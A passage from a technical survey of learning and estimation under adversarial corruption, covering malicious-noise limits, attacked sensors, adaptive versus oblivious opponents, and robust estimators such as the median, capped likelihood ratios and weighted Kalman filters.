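- newsletters with the wrong label, with probability η.

At η = 1/11, honest newsletter examples and planted ones each make up 1/11 of the data, or about 9.1%. If newsletters are really spam, the honest examples label them as spam and the planted ones label them as wanted. If they are really wanted, the honest and planted labels are swapped, and the data look exactly the same. A learner that settles on either rule therefore misclassifies every newsletter, or 10% of all mail, in one of the two cases. More examples don't help, because the labels remain evenly split. An opponent who can corrupt more than 1/11 of the examples can produce the same split by leaving the extra ones alone.

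Random label noise at the same 9.1% rate would raise the number of examples needed by only about half. When an opponent corrupts the examples, though, a stricter error target lowers the tolerable noise rate. To guarantee an error below 1%, the learner needs a malicious noise rate below 0.99%.

Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, gives a higher limit of 2ε/(1 + 2ε), or about 17% for a target error of 10%. The same argument gives this limit if the learner may classify each newsletter by tossing a coin. The learner is then wrong about only half of them, so the opponent has to attack a kind of mail that is twice as common. Under both limits, the tolerable rate of corruption is roughly proportional to the target error.

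The harm the opponent can do depends on what he may choose. If chance determines which examples he can corrupt and he can change only their labels, Diochnos shows that learning is no harder than under random label noise, so any rate below one half is tolerable. But if he can pick which examples to relabel, he can relabel half of the newsletters, which are only 5% of all examples, and again leave their labels evenly split.

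This kind of tampering also shows a weakness in a common guarantee. In the agnostic model, which Servedio describes, the labels may be wrong in any pattern, and the learner only has to predict those labels almost as well as the best rule in some class. After the opponent has relabelled half of the newsletters, each rule disagrees with 5% of the labels, so a learner can pick either one and meet the agnostic standard, even though one of them misjudges every newsletter.

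These limits depend only on the information in the data, and practical methods can tolerate much less corruption. Kearns and Li found a general way to make an efficient learning algorithm resist malicious noise, but Servedio puts the noise rate it tolerates at roughly log(s)/s, where s is the number of examples the algorithm needs with clean data. For an algorithm that needs 1,000 examples, that is around 1%.

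### Sensors

A robot or a power plant has a state, such as a set of positions, speeds or temperatures, which its controller estimates from sensor readings. The sensors may measure different things. If the controller has a model of how the state changes over time, it can often infer a speed from several position readings.

Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, ask how many sensors an attacker can take over before the controller can no longer recover the system's state. They assume the state follows a known linear rule, the honest sensors are exact, and the attacker controls the same q sensors throughout but can make them report any numbers. The controller can recover the state if and only if every pair of different states would produce different readings on more than 2q sensors.

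To see why, suppose two states A and B differ in their readings on only 2q sensors, and divide these into two groups of q. If the state is A, the attacker makes the first group report what it would in state B. If the state is B, the attacker makes the second group report what it would in state A. In both cases the first group points to B, the second group points to A, and the other sensors fit both.

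The controller can therefore correct the attack only if the attacker controls fewer than half of the N sensors. Fawzi and colleagues proved that for almost all linear systems, the controller can correct the largest number of attacked sensors this allows, which is N/2 − 1, rounded up. That is one sensor out of three or four, and two out of five or six. Taking more readings than the state has components does not raise this number. The method that always reaches this limit searches for the smallest set of attacked sensors that could explain the readings, which can take impractically long when there are many sensors. A faster approximation sometimes corrects fewer.

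*Secure Set-based State Estimation for Safety-Critical Applications under Adversarial Attacks on Sensors* (Niazi, Chong and colleagues, 2023) compares how ordinary noise and attacks affect the error bounds of standard secure estimators. If an attacker controls fewer than half of the sensors, the error depends only on the size of the noise, even though every sensor is noisy. Once the attacker controls half, the error also depends on the size of the false readings, which the attacker can make arbitrarily large.

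### Detecting an attack and correcting it

An agent can sometimes detect that someone has tampered with its evidence but not undo the damage. If one of three thermometers in a room disagrees with the other two, and at most one is false, the agent can discard the outlying reading. If two may be false, the disagreement still reveals tampering, but the agent can't tell which reading to trust. If all three are false and agree, the agent can't detect the tampering by comparing them.

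Tang, Kuijper and colleagues (2018), in *Linear system security*, express this with a security index, which is the smallest number of sensors an attacker must control to mount an undetectable attack. Let the index be d. Without noise, the agent can detect any attack on fewer than d sensors, but it can be sure of correcting only attacks on fewer than d/2. In their example, a system has seven sensors and an index of five:

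| Attacked sensors | Can the agent always detect the attack? | Can it always correct the attack? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 or 4 | Yes | No |
| 5 or more | No | No |

The factor of two arises because an attacker has to make the readings match another state completely to avoid detection, but only has to leave them halfway between two states to prevent correction. Similarly, a learner that knows each message has one correct label can tell that something is wrong when newsletters arrive with both labels, but it can't tell which label is right.

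Detection is useful if the agent can do something safe when it is unsure, such as stop or ask a person. But an attacker who only wants to stop the agent then needs to corrupt fewer sensors than one who wants to deceive it unnoticed.

### The argument behind the limits

All three limits arise because the opponent can make two possible truths indistinguishable. The two truths call for different answers, but the agent sees the same evidence under both. The likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is then 1, so the evidence leaves the odds between them unchanged. Any method will give the first answer with the same probability whichever truth holds, so it cannot be right more than half the time in both cases.

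Each limit depends on how much the evidence for the two possible truths would differ without tampering. Two states of a system may differ in every sensor reading, in which case the opponent must corrupt half of the readings. Long messages differ in about half of their bits, so he must corrupt about a quarter of the bits. The two rules about newsletters differ on only a tenth of the mail, so he must corrupt 5% of the examples if he can pick them and 9.1% if the examples he can corrupt are selected at random.

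An agent can tolerate more corruption if it needs a less precise answer. A mail filter that is allowed to misclassify 30% of mail can tolerate malicious noise up to 23%, and a receiver who needs only a yes or no can tolerate flips in almost half of the bits. Similar arguments explain why a group without signed messages can reliably reach agreement only if fewer than a third of its members are liars, and why no sensible estimate of an average is reliable when half of the data are corrupted.

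Random error usually leaves two hypotheses distinguishable, because it doesn't depend on which hypotheses the agent is trying to tell apart. If 40% of labels are flipped at random, spam newsletters will be labeled spam about 60% of the time and wanted newsletters about 40% of the time. Enough examples will reveal the difference.

### What remains possible beyond the limit

An agent that can't identify the single right answer may still be able to narrow the answers down to a short list. In list decoding, the receiver returns several candidate messages and guarantees that the true one is among them. Langberg and colleagues cite codes that achieve this with a list of L messages at a rate of

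1 − H(p)(1 + 1/L).

At p = 0.25, a causal opponent reduces the ordinary capacity to zero, but a receiver who only has to narrow the message to a list of ten can still get 108 bits of message per 1,000 sent. The guarantee holds even if the opponent sees the whole string in advance. A receiver who picks from the list at random is right at least one time in ten, and one with other information may be able to pick correctly. When the opponent can flip less than a quarter of the bits, Chen and colleagues' decoder gets that information from the string itself. It makes a short list from the first part of the string, then uses the second part to choose, because the opponent has too few flips left there to hide the answer.

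Learning theorists apply the same idea to data in which honest examples are a minority, and call it list-decodable learning. If only a fifth of the data are honest, an opponent can fill the rest with four invented data sets that look just as genuine. A learner then cannot identify the real one, but it can aim for a short list, here of at least five answers, that includes one close to the truth.

For a quantity such as a temperature or position, the agent can return a set of values that is certain to contain the true one. The method of Niazi and colleagues does this even if the attacker controls all but one of the sensors, provided the uncompromised sensors are enough to determine the state. The agent must also know limits on the noise and on the system's starting state.

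In one example, the true state is 4, and three sensors measure it to within 0.1 unless attacked. The attacker controls two of them and makes them read about −6, while the honest one reads 3.93. A majority vote would return −6. The set-based method returns two intervals, from −6.12 to −5.9 and from 3.83 to 4.03, and the state must lie in one of them. That may be all the agent needs to know. For example, if the system is safe at any value below 10, it is safe in both intervals. The agent also knows from the system's behaviour that the state must lie between −20 and 20, so it discards any reading that would put the state outside that range, which limits how far the attacker can stretch the set. The method can require a lot of computation, because a careful attacker can make the number of possible regions grow exponentially over time unless the agent merges some of them and accepts a less precise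 answer.

Recovering a single answer requires an extra assumption. If one sensor were known to be beyond the attacker's reach, it would show which of the two intervals is correct. For messages, Dey and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a short secret shared by sender and receiver restores the full capacity of 1 − H(p), even against an opponent who sees the whole string.

Some methods make such an assumption less explicitly. In *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks*, Liu (2025) recovered the exact state of a simulated system with four of its six sensors under attack, and describes the earlier limit of one half as too conservative. In this system, a few successive readings from any one sensor are enough to work out the whole state, so the method calculates a candidate state from each sensor and looks for a value that appears at least twice. The two unattacked sensors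 gave the same state, and the four attacked ones gave four different states.

The limit that Fawzi and colleagues proved still holds, because the method fails if the attacked sensors agree on a false state. Liu acknowledges this but considers such an attack very hard, since it requires exact knowledge of the system and coordinated false readings. Yet an attacker with that knowledge could choose a false state, calculate what each of the four attacked sensors would report if it were true, and send those numbers. Four sensors would then support the false state and two the true one. In the simulation, the attacker instead added a nearly constant amount to two of the attacked sensors and a wave to each of the other two, without trying to make them consistent. The method therefore protects against large, uncoordinated faults in most of the sensors, but not against an attacker who knows how the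 agent reasons.

Without assuming that the attacker is clumsy, Liu proves only the weaker kind of guarantee. If any two of the six sensors are enough to determine the state, the agent can calculate it from each of the 15 possible pairs, and the true state must be among the results.

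## Does it help to hide the evidence from the opponent?

An opponent who flips bits in a message can do less damage if he sees less of it, so an agent might protect itself by keeping its evidence private. For many problems, though, the agent can get similar protection by collecting far more evidence than it needs and using only a random part of it. Hiding the evidence can matter less than whether the opponent chooses which observations to corrupt and whether he can watch the agent and react.

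### Two opponents with the same budget

An oblivious opponent chooses the corruption before the data is drawn, while an adaptive opponent sees the data first. Both may know the agent's method and the distribution of the honest data. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2026) defines both opponents by a cost function ρ(x, y) for changing an observation x into y. The function is zero if the observation is left unchanged and infinite if the change is forbidden.

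The adaptive opponent sees a sample x₁, …, xₙ and may replace it with any y₁, …, yₙ for which

(ρ(x₁, y₁) + … + ρ(xₙ, yₙ)) / n ≤ 1.

The oblivious opponent replaces the honest distribution D with another distribution D′, and the agent receives independent draws from D′. The opponent may choose any D′ that he could produce by altering draws from D one at a time, at an average cost of at most 1 per draw.

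For example, if the cost function assigns 1/η to every change, both opponents can alter a fraction η of the data. Other cost functions describe opponents who can only delete observations or only change labels.

### Using a random part of the evidence

Take any method that works on n observations. Blanc and Valiant change it in one way: the agent collects a larger pool of m observations, picks n of them at random, and runs the old method on those. They prove that if m is of the order of

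n⁴ (ln d)² / ε⁴,

the new method does as well against the adaptive opponent as the old one did against the oblivious opponent. More exactly, for any yes-or-no test of the method's output, the highest probability of a "yes" that each opponent can bring about differs by at most ε. The tolerable share of corruption stays the same.

Here d is the number of values the opponent can give any one observation, including its original value. If he can only delete observations or flip yes-or-no labels, d is 2. If he can write anything, d is the number of possible observations. For 1,000-bit texts, d is 2¹⁰⁰⁰, and the bound is a million times larger than for deletions.

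Random selection helps because the opponent does not know which observations the method will use, so he cannot tailor his changes to them. He also learns little from reading the pool, because a large pool closely resembles the distribution it came from, which the oblivious opponent already knows.

An adaptive opponent can still choose his plan after seeing the pool. Suppose the data are fair coin tosses and he may change half of them. He can turn the whole pool into heads if heads are in the majority, and into tails otherwise. No single oblivious plan produces this result, but an oblivious opponent can produce it by tossing a coin to choose between "all heads" and "all tails". A random choice between two plans cannot succeed more often than the better plan does alone, so the adaptive opponent gains nothing. Blanc and Valiant prove that, after subsampling, every adaptive strategy is close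 to a random choice among oblivious ones.

The bound is too large to follow in practice. For n = 100, ε = 0.1 and an opponent who only deletes, it comes to about 500 billion observations, not counting an unstated constant. The agent may often need far fewer, but some increase is unavoidable.

### When secrecy saves data

An agent can test whether a stream of posts comes from a million or 100 million equally active accounts by looking for an account that appears twice. Among 3,000 posts there are about 4.5 million pairs, so with a million accounts the chance of a repeat is about 99%. With 100 million accounts, the chance is at most 9%, even if an oblivious opponent has suppressed half of them in advance.

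An adaptive opponent who is allowed to delete half of 6,000 posts can defeat this test. With a million accounts, the posts contain only about 18 matching pairs, and he deletes one post from each. The agent then sees no repeats, whichever number is true.

The agent can defeat the opponent by collecting a larger pool of posts and checking a random sample. If there are a million accounts and the agent collects 10 million posts, the opponent can delete half and the remaining 5 million will still average at least five per account. A random 3,000 of those will include two from the same account with a probability of at least 97%, compared with less than 20% if there are 100 million accounts. Blanc and Valiant prove that estimating the size of a set of up to m members takes about √m observations against an oblivious deleter and about m against an adaptive one, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

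Canonne and colleagues found another gap, in testing whether data with many dimensions centre on zero. Let D be the number of dimensions, α the smallest distance from zero that the test must detect, and η the share of corrupted samples. Up to logarithmic factors, the agent needs

max(√D/α², Dη²/α⁴)

samples against an adaptive opponent, but only

max(√D/α², Dη³/α⁴, min(D^(2/3) η^(2/3)/α^(8/3), Dη/α²))

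against an oblivious one. With 10,000 dimensions, a distance of 0.01 and slightly less than 1% corruption, that is roughly 100 million samples against the adaptive opponent and one million against the oblivious one. The requirement has risen from n to n^(4/3).

The opponent gains here by seeing the direction of the honest samples' sum, which is never exactly zero. The standard test measures the length of the sum, so a planted sample that points in the same direction increases the result. With 1,000 samples in 10,000 dimensions, one such sample of ordinary length raises the sum's squared length by about 4.5 standard deviations. If the opponent has to choose a direction without seeing the honest samples, the effect is typically a hundred times smaller.

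Secrecy makes no such difference when the agent estimates the centre instead of testing it. Estimation takes about D/α² samples against either opponent, or 100 million in this example. Secrecy also doesn't seem to help an agent with limited computing power. The test that needs only a million samples is too slow to be practical, and Canonne and colleagues prove that a large class of fast methods needs the larger number even against an oblivious opponent.

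On infinite domains, more data may not close the gap. *Distribution Learnability and Robustness* (2024) shows that if an agent can learn every distribution in a class from clean samples, it can still do so after an oblivious opponent adds bad data, with an error proportional to the share he adds. *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (Lechner, Bie and Kamath, 2025) constructs a class for which this fails if the opponent sees the clean samples before adding his own. No amount of data then keeps the error within any fixed multiple of his share. This is consistent with Blanc and Valiant's theorem, whose bound becomes infinite when the opponent can choose among infinitely many values. Lechner and colleagues call their example somewhat contrived, and a computer that stores each observation in a fixed number of bits has a finite domain.

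The other extreme is the choice between two fully specified distributions. Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, show that seeing the data then helps the opponent no more than a slightly larger budget would. Up to a constant factor, the agent needs no more data against an adaptive opponent with budget η than against an oblivious one with budget 1.01η, and 1.01 can be replaced by any number greater than 1.

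For some pairs of distributions, however, even a tiny relative increase in the opponent's budget η multiplies the required sample size many times over. A test designed for a budget just below the true one can fail completely, with its two error rates adding up to nearly 100% as the data grow. For these problems, misjudging the opponent's budget is a greater risk to an agent than letting the opponent see the data.

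Canonne and colleagues suggest keeping training data secret as a partial defence against poisoning, while Blanc and Valiant read their theorem as showing that private data are not much more robust than public data. These results are compatible because secrecy can reduce the evidence an agent needs, sometimes by a factor of a hundred or more, but on finite domains, when evidence is plentiful, it does not let the agent withstand a larger share of corrupted evidence.

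### Choosing where to corrupt

Under malicious noise, an opponent can read everything, but chance picks which examples he may replace. In the nasty noise model, he reads the whole data set and chooses the examples himself. If the learner has unlimited computing power and must settle on one rule, letting the opponent choose at most halves the rate of corruption it can tolerate, as in the newsletter example.

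Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, compare the two models for learners that must run fast. A learner that must work for any distribution of inputs can tolerate the same rate of nasty noise as of malicious noise, though its error rises by about η. If it only has to work for one known distribution, the tolerable rates can differ by any factor, assuming one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and much of cryptography relies on them.

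The gap shrinks to a factor of two for learners that ignore contradictions. The output of such a learner doesn't change when the same input is added once with each label, so adding a copy of an example with the opposite label has the same effect as deleting the original. A malicious opponent can therefore imitate one nasty replacement with two additions, one to cancel the old example and one to insert the new.

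The choice of place matters far more when observations depend on one another. Hopkins and Li (2024), in *Adversarially-Robust Inference on Trees via Belief Propagation*, study a signal that spreads through a tree like a rumour. One person starts with "yes" or "no" and tells k others, each of them tells k more, and so on for t generations. Each person repeats what they heard with probability (1 + b)/2 and otherwise says the opposite. The agent hears only the last generation and estimates the probability that the rumour began as "yes".

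Belief propagation computes this probability by working back up the tree. Let Xᵢ be the probability that a person's i-th listener said "yes" minus the probability that the listener said "no", given the evidence below that listener. The odds that the person said "yes" are then

(1 + bX₁)/(1 − bX₁) × … × (1 + bXₖ)/(1 − bXₖ),

so each listener adds a term to the log-odds. If kb² is greater than 1, the last generation carries information about the start of the rumour however many generations there are.

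Hopkins and Li compare two opponents who both see every answer in the last generation. One chooses which answers to flip, while the other chooses which of a randomly marked set to flip. The table is calculated for people who repeat the rumour correctly 60% of the time (b = 0.2).

| Who decides which answers are false | What share of the answers matters |
|---|---|
| Chance alone | The agent can tolerate any share below 50% |
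| Chance marks the answers, the opponent decides whether to flip them | The agent can tolerate 5%, but not 33% |
| The opponent alone | About 0.03% defeats the agent after five generations, and 0.00001% after ten |

The first row requires kb² > 1 and many generations. The 5% tolerance requires more listeners per person, with kb² greater than a constant times log(k/(1 − b)). Hopkins and Li prove that ordinary belief propagation then withstands a share of b/4, though they did not try to find the best constant. It is an open question whether the agent can withstand this opponent all the way down to kb² = 1.

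Of the listeners below someone who said "yes", 60% also say "yes", compared with 40% of those below someone who said "no". The limit is 33% because an opponent who can flip a third of the "yes" answers in the first group can reduce 60% to 40%, making that group look like the second.

An opponent who chooses which answers to flip needs far fewer flips because he can work down from the top of the tree. To make a "yes" at the start look like a "no", he only has to change what a fifth of the first listeners appear to have said. For each of those, he only has to change a fifth of the next generation, and so on, so he flips a share of just bᵗ in the last generation. These flips all fall in a few branches. Hopkins and Li show that an agent can withstand chosen flips if they are spread out, with no more than a fixed number in any branch of a certain height. The agent first flips a few answers at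 random, which limits how much any one answer can reveal, and then runs belief propagation.

Subsampling does not correct clustered flips, because a random sample of the last generation contains the same branches with the same share of false answers. Blanc and Valiant's theorem does not apply, since it assumes that the honest observations are independent.

Robustness also depends on the agent's method. A majority vote of the last generation works under random noise whenever kb² > 1. But *How Robust are Reconstruction Thresholds for Community Detection?* (2015) shows that an opponent can control the vote just by removing people who agree with the original rumour but contradict the person they heard it from.

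A similar divide appears when an agent tracks a moving object from noisy readings. *Kalman Filtering with Adversarial Corruptions* (2021) gives a method that works nearly as well as if the agent knew which readings were clean, provided that the corruptions occur at random times. Hopkins and Li note that the same paper rules out good tracking when the opponent chooses the times.

### An opponent who watches and reacts

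In Blanc and Valiant's model, the opponent makes all his changes at once, before the agent draws its random subsample. Their guarantee does not cover an opponent who sees which observations the agent keeps and then chooses later observations.

*The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling* (Ben-Eliezer and Yogev, 2019) describes a simple attack on an agent that keeps each incoming number with some fixed probability. The opponent first sends 0.5. If the agent keeps it, the opponent moves to the range above 0.5, and otherwise to the range below. He then sends the midpoint of the new range, and so on. Suppose the agent keeps 0.5, discards 0.75, keeps 0.625 and discards 0.6875. The two numbers it kept are smaller than the two it discarded. However long the game lasts, the agent's sample consists of the smallest numbers in the stream, so the sample's median is badly wrong even though the agent chose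 at random.

The attack needs ever finer numbers, which limits it in practice. If only a million values are possible, the opponent runs out of midpoints after about 20 rounds. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev prove that a random sample of fixed size k, which the agent updates as items arrive, stays representative against any such opponent if

k ≥ 2 (ln R + ln(2/δ)) / ε².

R is the number of ranges whose share of the stream the sample must match to within ε, and δ is the permitted risk of failure. To cover all ranges within a million possible values, with ε and δ both at 5%, a sample of about 24,500 items is enough for a stream of any length. Without an opponent who reacts, the required sample size would not grow with the number of possible values.

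An opponent can also learn an agent's secrets from its answers. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (Woodruff and Zhou, 2026) describes a program that estimates the sum of the squared counts of many items from a few running totals. Each item adds to or subtracts from each total according to secret random signs. An opponent tries the items one by one, checks the estimate, and keeps only those that raise it enough. The kept items then match the signs, even though the opponent never sees the signs. With 10,000 items, the true value is at most 10,000, but the estimate can reach a value on the order of a million.

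Woodruff and Zhou point out that this can happen without any hostile intent. A recommendation system learns from what its users watch, and they choose from what it recommended, so its later data depend on its own earlier random choices. One remedy is to add random noise to the answers, which hides those choices for longer. Another is to use a method that makes no random choices, so there are none to hide. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev note that any such method that works on a stream fixed in advance also works against an opponent who reacts, although it may be more complicated and need more memory than a randomized one.

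## How can an update limit the pull of any one observation?

A random sample of corrupted evidence contains about the same share of false observations as the whole, so the agent still needs an update rule that limits how far a few of them can move its beliefs. Robust statistics offers several, some of which work against an adversary, while others work mainly because random errors aren't all in the same direction.

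### The mean and the median

Suppose seven thermometers in a room read

19.7, 19.8, 19.9, 20.0, 20.1, 20.2, 20.3.

Their mean and median (the middle value) are both 20.0. If an opponent changes the lowest reading to 90, the mean rises to 30.0 and the median to 20.1. Changing it to 900 instead raises the mean to 145.8, but the median is still 20.1.

The influence of a value on an estimate is how much the estimate shifts when a tiny share of data is added at that value, divided by that share. For the mean, the influence equals the distance between the value and the mean, so it has no limit. For the median of data that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the influence is 1.25 up or down, however extreme the value.

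The breakdown point is the smallest share of bad data that can push an estimate arbitrarily far. A single bad reading can do this to the mean. The median of seven readings breaks down only when four are bad, and for large samples the median's breakdown point is about one half.

An estimate can be badly wrong before it breaks down. Take the earlier case of thermometers that are typically off by 1 degree, with an opponent who controls a tenth of them. He shifts the median most by putting all his readings on the same side of it. If he puts them above it, 5/9 of the honest readings lie below the median, which is then 0.14 degrees too high. With 30% of the readings he can shift it by 0.57 degrees, and with 49% by 2.1. If he can choose which readings to replace, he can shift it by 0.25 degrees by replacing a tenth of them, all low ones. As with the mean, more data does not reduce these shifts.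 The median also needs 57% more readings than the mean to reach the same precision when nobody has tampered with them.

### Capping the likelihood ratio

An agent can also limit how far one report moves its log-odds for a hypothesis H. Suppose a source sends four kinds of report. It sends "strongly for" with probability 49.5% if H is true and 0.5% if H is false, and "weakly for" with probability 40% if H is true and 10% if H is false. For "strongly against" and "weakly against", these probabilities are swapped.

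The statistician Peter Huber worked out in 1965 where the cap should be. As Vallinayagam and colleagues present his result, if a share e of the reports may be planted, the cap c is the solution of

p(A)/c − q(A) = e/(1 − e).

Here A is the set of reports whose ordinary likelihood ratio exceeds c, and p(A) and q(A) are their total probabilities if H is true and if it is false. Solving for c gives

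c = (1 − e)p(A) / ((1 − e)q(A) + e),

which is the likelihood ratio of these reports when an opponent spends his whole budget on faking them. A second equation sets a lower limit for reports against H.

| Report | Ordinary ratio | With 1% planted | With 10% planted | With 20% planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly for | 99 | 33 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| Weakly for | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2.5 |

With a budget of 10%, a strong report counts for hardly more than a weak one. At a budget of about 44%, the cap reaches 1 and the reports carry no information.

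Suppose the agent starts from even odds and receives three honest reports weakly against H and one planted report strongly for it. Without a cap, the total ratio is 99/64, so the planted report outweighs the other three and the agent believes H with probability 61%. With the cap for 10%, the probability is 6%.

Huber proved that no test has a lower worst-case error than the capped one against opponents within the budget. This guarantee assumes that planted reports are a limited share of the total, so it doesn't cover a 10% chance that one author wrote all of them. Five strong reports, each capped at 4.3, still multiply to about 1,400, even though the total ratio in the single-author case could never exceed 10.

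### Many small shifts

An agent often has to estimate many numbers at once, for example the average of 10,000 measurements taken on each of many patients. It could take the median of each measurement separately. But a planted record can be false in all 10,000 places, so an opponent with a tenth of the records can shift every median by 0.14 standard deviations. The distance between the estimate and the truth is then

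0.14 × √10,000 = 14.

In general the error grows with the square root of the number of dimensions, d.

Removing unusual records doesn't solve the problem. With a standard deviation of 1 in every dimension, honest records lie about √d = 100 from the true centre, each in a different direction. The opponent can put all his records at that same distance in a single direction. None is unusually far out, but together they move the mean by 10.

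They do leave a trace, because the data now vary far too much in that direction. The variance along it is about 900, where honest data would give 1. More generally, if a share e of planted records shifts the mean by s, they must lie s/e away on average in the direction of the shift. That adds a variance of at least

s²(1 − e)/e.

If an opponent uses a tenth of the records to shift the mean by 1, this adds 9 to the variance in the direction of the shift. The opponent therefore can't shift the mean far without increasing the variance in some direction, which the agent can look for.

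*Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2017) describes filtering algorithms that use this fact. When the variance of the honest data is 1 in every direction, one version works as follows.

1. Give every record a weight of 1, then compute the weighted mean and covariance.
2. Find the direction in which the variance is largest.
3. If that variance is close to 1, stop and return the mean.
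4. Otherwise, score each record by its squared distance from the mean along that direction.
5. Multiply each record's weight by 1 − score/(highest score), and go back to the first computation.

In the example, the planted records score about 8,100 and lose all or nearly all of their weight, and the honest ones score about 100 and lose about 1%. Some honest records always lose weight, but while the excess variance is large, most of it comes from planted records, so the planted records lose more weight in total. At least one record's weight drops to zero in each round, so the process eventually ends.

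A cleverer opponent spreads his records over many directions to keep the variance low in each. But the whole shift of the mean lies along one direction. If the variance there is close to 1, the shift is small, whatever the other 9,999 dimensions look like. For data that follow a bell curve in every direction, the final error is at most a constant times

e√(ln(1/e)),

with no dependence on d. This holds even if the opponent sees all the honest data first and picks which records to replace, as long as e is below some constant. No method can do better than an error of order e.

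The guarantee requires on the order of d/e² records, or a million in this example, and the agent has to know the variance of the uncorrupted records. If it knows only that this variance is at most 1 in every direction, the error is of order √e. At 1% corruption, that is about five times the guaranteed error, ignoring constants.

### Tempering the likelihood

Bayesian statisticians have mostly treated this as a problem of noise. *Robust Bayesian Inference via Coarsening* (Miller and Dunson, 2015) starts from the premise that models are never exactly right. A large enough sample will expose any small error in the model, and the ordinary posterior then puts nearly all its probability on whichever hypothesis best compensates for that error.

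Their coarsened posterior does not condition on the exact data. It conditions on the event that the model produced data whose overall distribution lies within some distance of what the agent observed. The agent doesn't know the right distance, so it gets an exponential distribution with mean 1/α. If the agent measures distance by relative entropy (the average logarithm of the ratio between observed and modelled probabilities), the result is approximately

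posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^ζ, with ζ = 1/(1 + n/α).

Tempering raises the likelihood to a power ζ below 1. Each of the n observations then adds only ζ times its usual amount to the log-odds, so together they count as nζ observations, which is always less than α.

Miller and Dunson illustrate this with a coin that is either fair or has an unknown bias, at even prior odds. They set α to 1,250 to tolerate recording errors that shift the frequency of heads by about 0.02. If 51% of tosses come up heads, then by their formulas the ordinary posterior probability that the coin is fair is about 92% after 10,000 tosses and one in two million after 100,000. The tempered posterior probability is 96% after 100,000 tosses and stays there. If 56% of tosses come up heads, well outside the tolerance, the tempered probability is only 0.4%.

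In a simulated regression with 10,000 observations and a slightly curved relationship, the ordinary 95% intervals for three of six coefficients were far from the true values. The tempered intervals contained all six true values, though some were much wider than necessary.

Tempering also protects the coin-tosser from an opponent. If the opponent changes 2% of all tosses from tails to heads, the tempered posterior still gives "fair" a probability of 91%, however many tosses there are. This works because a toss can only be heads or tails. For a quantity without limits, such as a temperature, tempering gives no protection against extreme values, because it applies the same exponent to every observation. With a flat prior and a bell-curve model, the estimate is still the ordinary mean.

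Miller and Dunson prove that the coarsened posterior changes little when the data's distribution changes little, as measured by the distance the agent chose. Planting one reading in a thousand alters a small share of the data, but the change can be enormous in relative entropy. It would be small under other distances, but the agent would then lose the convenient formula that relative entropy allows. Even then, the theorem only shows that the effect vanishes as the corruption does, and gives no bound for an opponent who corrupts, say, 5% of the data.

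### Weighting each observation

A Kalman filter tracks a changing quantity, such as an object's position, by predicting the next reading and then correcting the prediction. Duran-Martin, Altamirano and colleagues (2024), in *Outlier-robust Kalman Filtering through Generalised Bayes*, raise the likelihood of each reading to its own power, w², which depends on how surprising the reading is. For a single quantity measured directly, let m be the prediction, S its variance, y the reading and R the variance of the noise. One version of the update is

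w² = 1 / (1 + (y − m)²/c²)

1/S′ = 1/S + w²/R

m′ = m + (w²S′/R)(y − m).

Setting w to 1 gives the ordinary filter. Another version sets w to 1 for readings within a threshold and to 0 beyond it.

If the prediction is 20 degrees, S and R are both 1, and c = 2, a reading of 22 moves the ordinary filter's estimate to 21 and the weighted filter's to 20.67. A reading of 120 moves them to 70 and 20.04. The most that any reading can move the weighted filter's estimate is 0.71 degrees, which happens when the reading is only 2.8 degrees above the prediction. Duran-Martin and colleagues prove more generally that one false reading, however extreme, has a bounded effect on the weighted filter's posterior but an unbounded effect on the ordinary filter's.

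In their experiments, a simulated object moved in two dimensions and 5% of its readings were centred on double the true position. Both weighted filters tracked the object well, while the ordinary filter did not. The weighted filters ran as fast as the ordinary one, whereas two earlier robust filters took 3.7 and 5.3 times as long, and one of those still failed. *Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning* (Duran-Martin, 2025) extended the method to detecting sudden changes in a data stream, where the unweighted version reported too many changes, and to averaging stock-index returns that included erroneous data points. The errors in these tests were random or accidental, so the results provide little evidence about errors that someone coordinates.

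### Plausible values that all lean one way

An opponent who knows about the weights will avoid extreme readings. The next table compares methods for estimating a constant from many readings with a standard deviation of 1, when the opponent controls a tenth of them. The two methods that use each reading's distance from the current estimate start with an estimate near the true value.

| Method | Shift if planted readings are 1,000 too high | Largest shift he can cause |
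|---|---|---|
| Mean | 100 | Unlimited |
| Tempered posterior, flat prior | 100 | Unlimited |
| Discarding readings more than 3 from the estimate | 0 | 0.35 |
| Weighting with c = 2 | Less than 0.001 | 0.18 |
| Median | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Discarding and weighting readings appear to work better than taking the median against crude errors, but worse against readings two or three degrees too high, which also occur by chance. Their apparent safety here also depends on the starting estimate, because both methods compare each reading with an estimate that earlier readings have already moved.

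Suppose the true temperature stays at 20, the opponent controls several readings in a row, and the filter above adds 0.5 to its variance between readings to allow for drift. If the filter rejects readings more than 3 degrees from its prediction, the opponent can send each one just under 3 degrees above it. Each reading moves the estimate by about 1.5 degrees, so after five the estimate is about 27.5. Genuine readings of around 20 are then far outside the threshold, and only about three in a million are accepted. Five planted readings move the smoothly weighted filter's estimate by a little over 4 degrees, and genuine readings then bring it back.

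Limiting the effect of each observation does not limit the combined effect of many. The method in *Kalman Filtering with Adversarial Corruptions* can withstand many corrupted readings at random times, as long as they make up less than half of the total, because it fits whole stretches of the tracked object's path at once. The paper also explains why a fixed limit on the readings would not be enough. An object that wanders at random for 10,000 steps typically ends up about 100 step lengths from its start. The limit has to be at least that wide to allow for genuine readings, so the opponent can send errors of the same size. A simple cut-off works reasonably well if something keeps pulling the object back to a fixed point.

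If the opponent can choose which readings to replace, 1% of 10,000 is enough to fake the end of the path. He invents a path that leaves the true one 200 steps before the end, then replaces a random half of the last 200 readings with readings from the invented path. Both paths then fit the evidence equally well.

### Brittle posteriors

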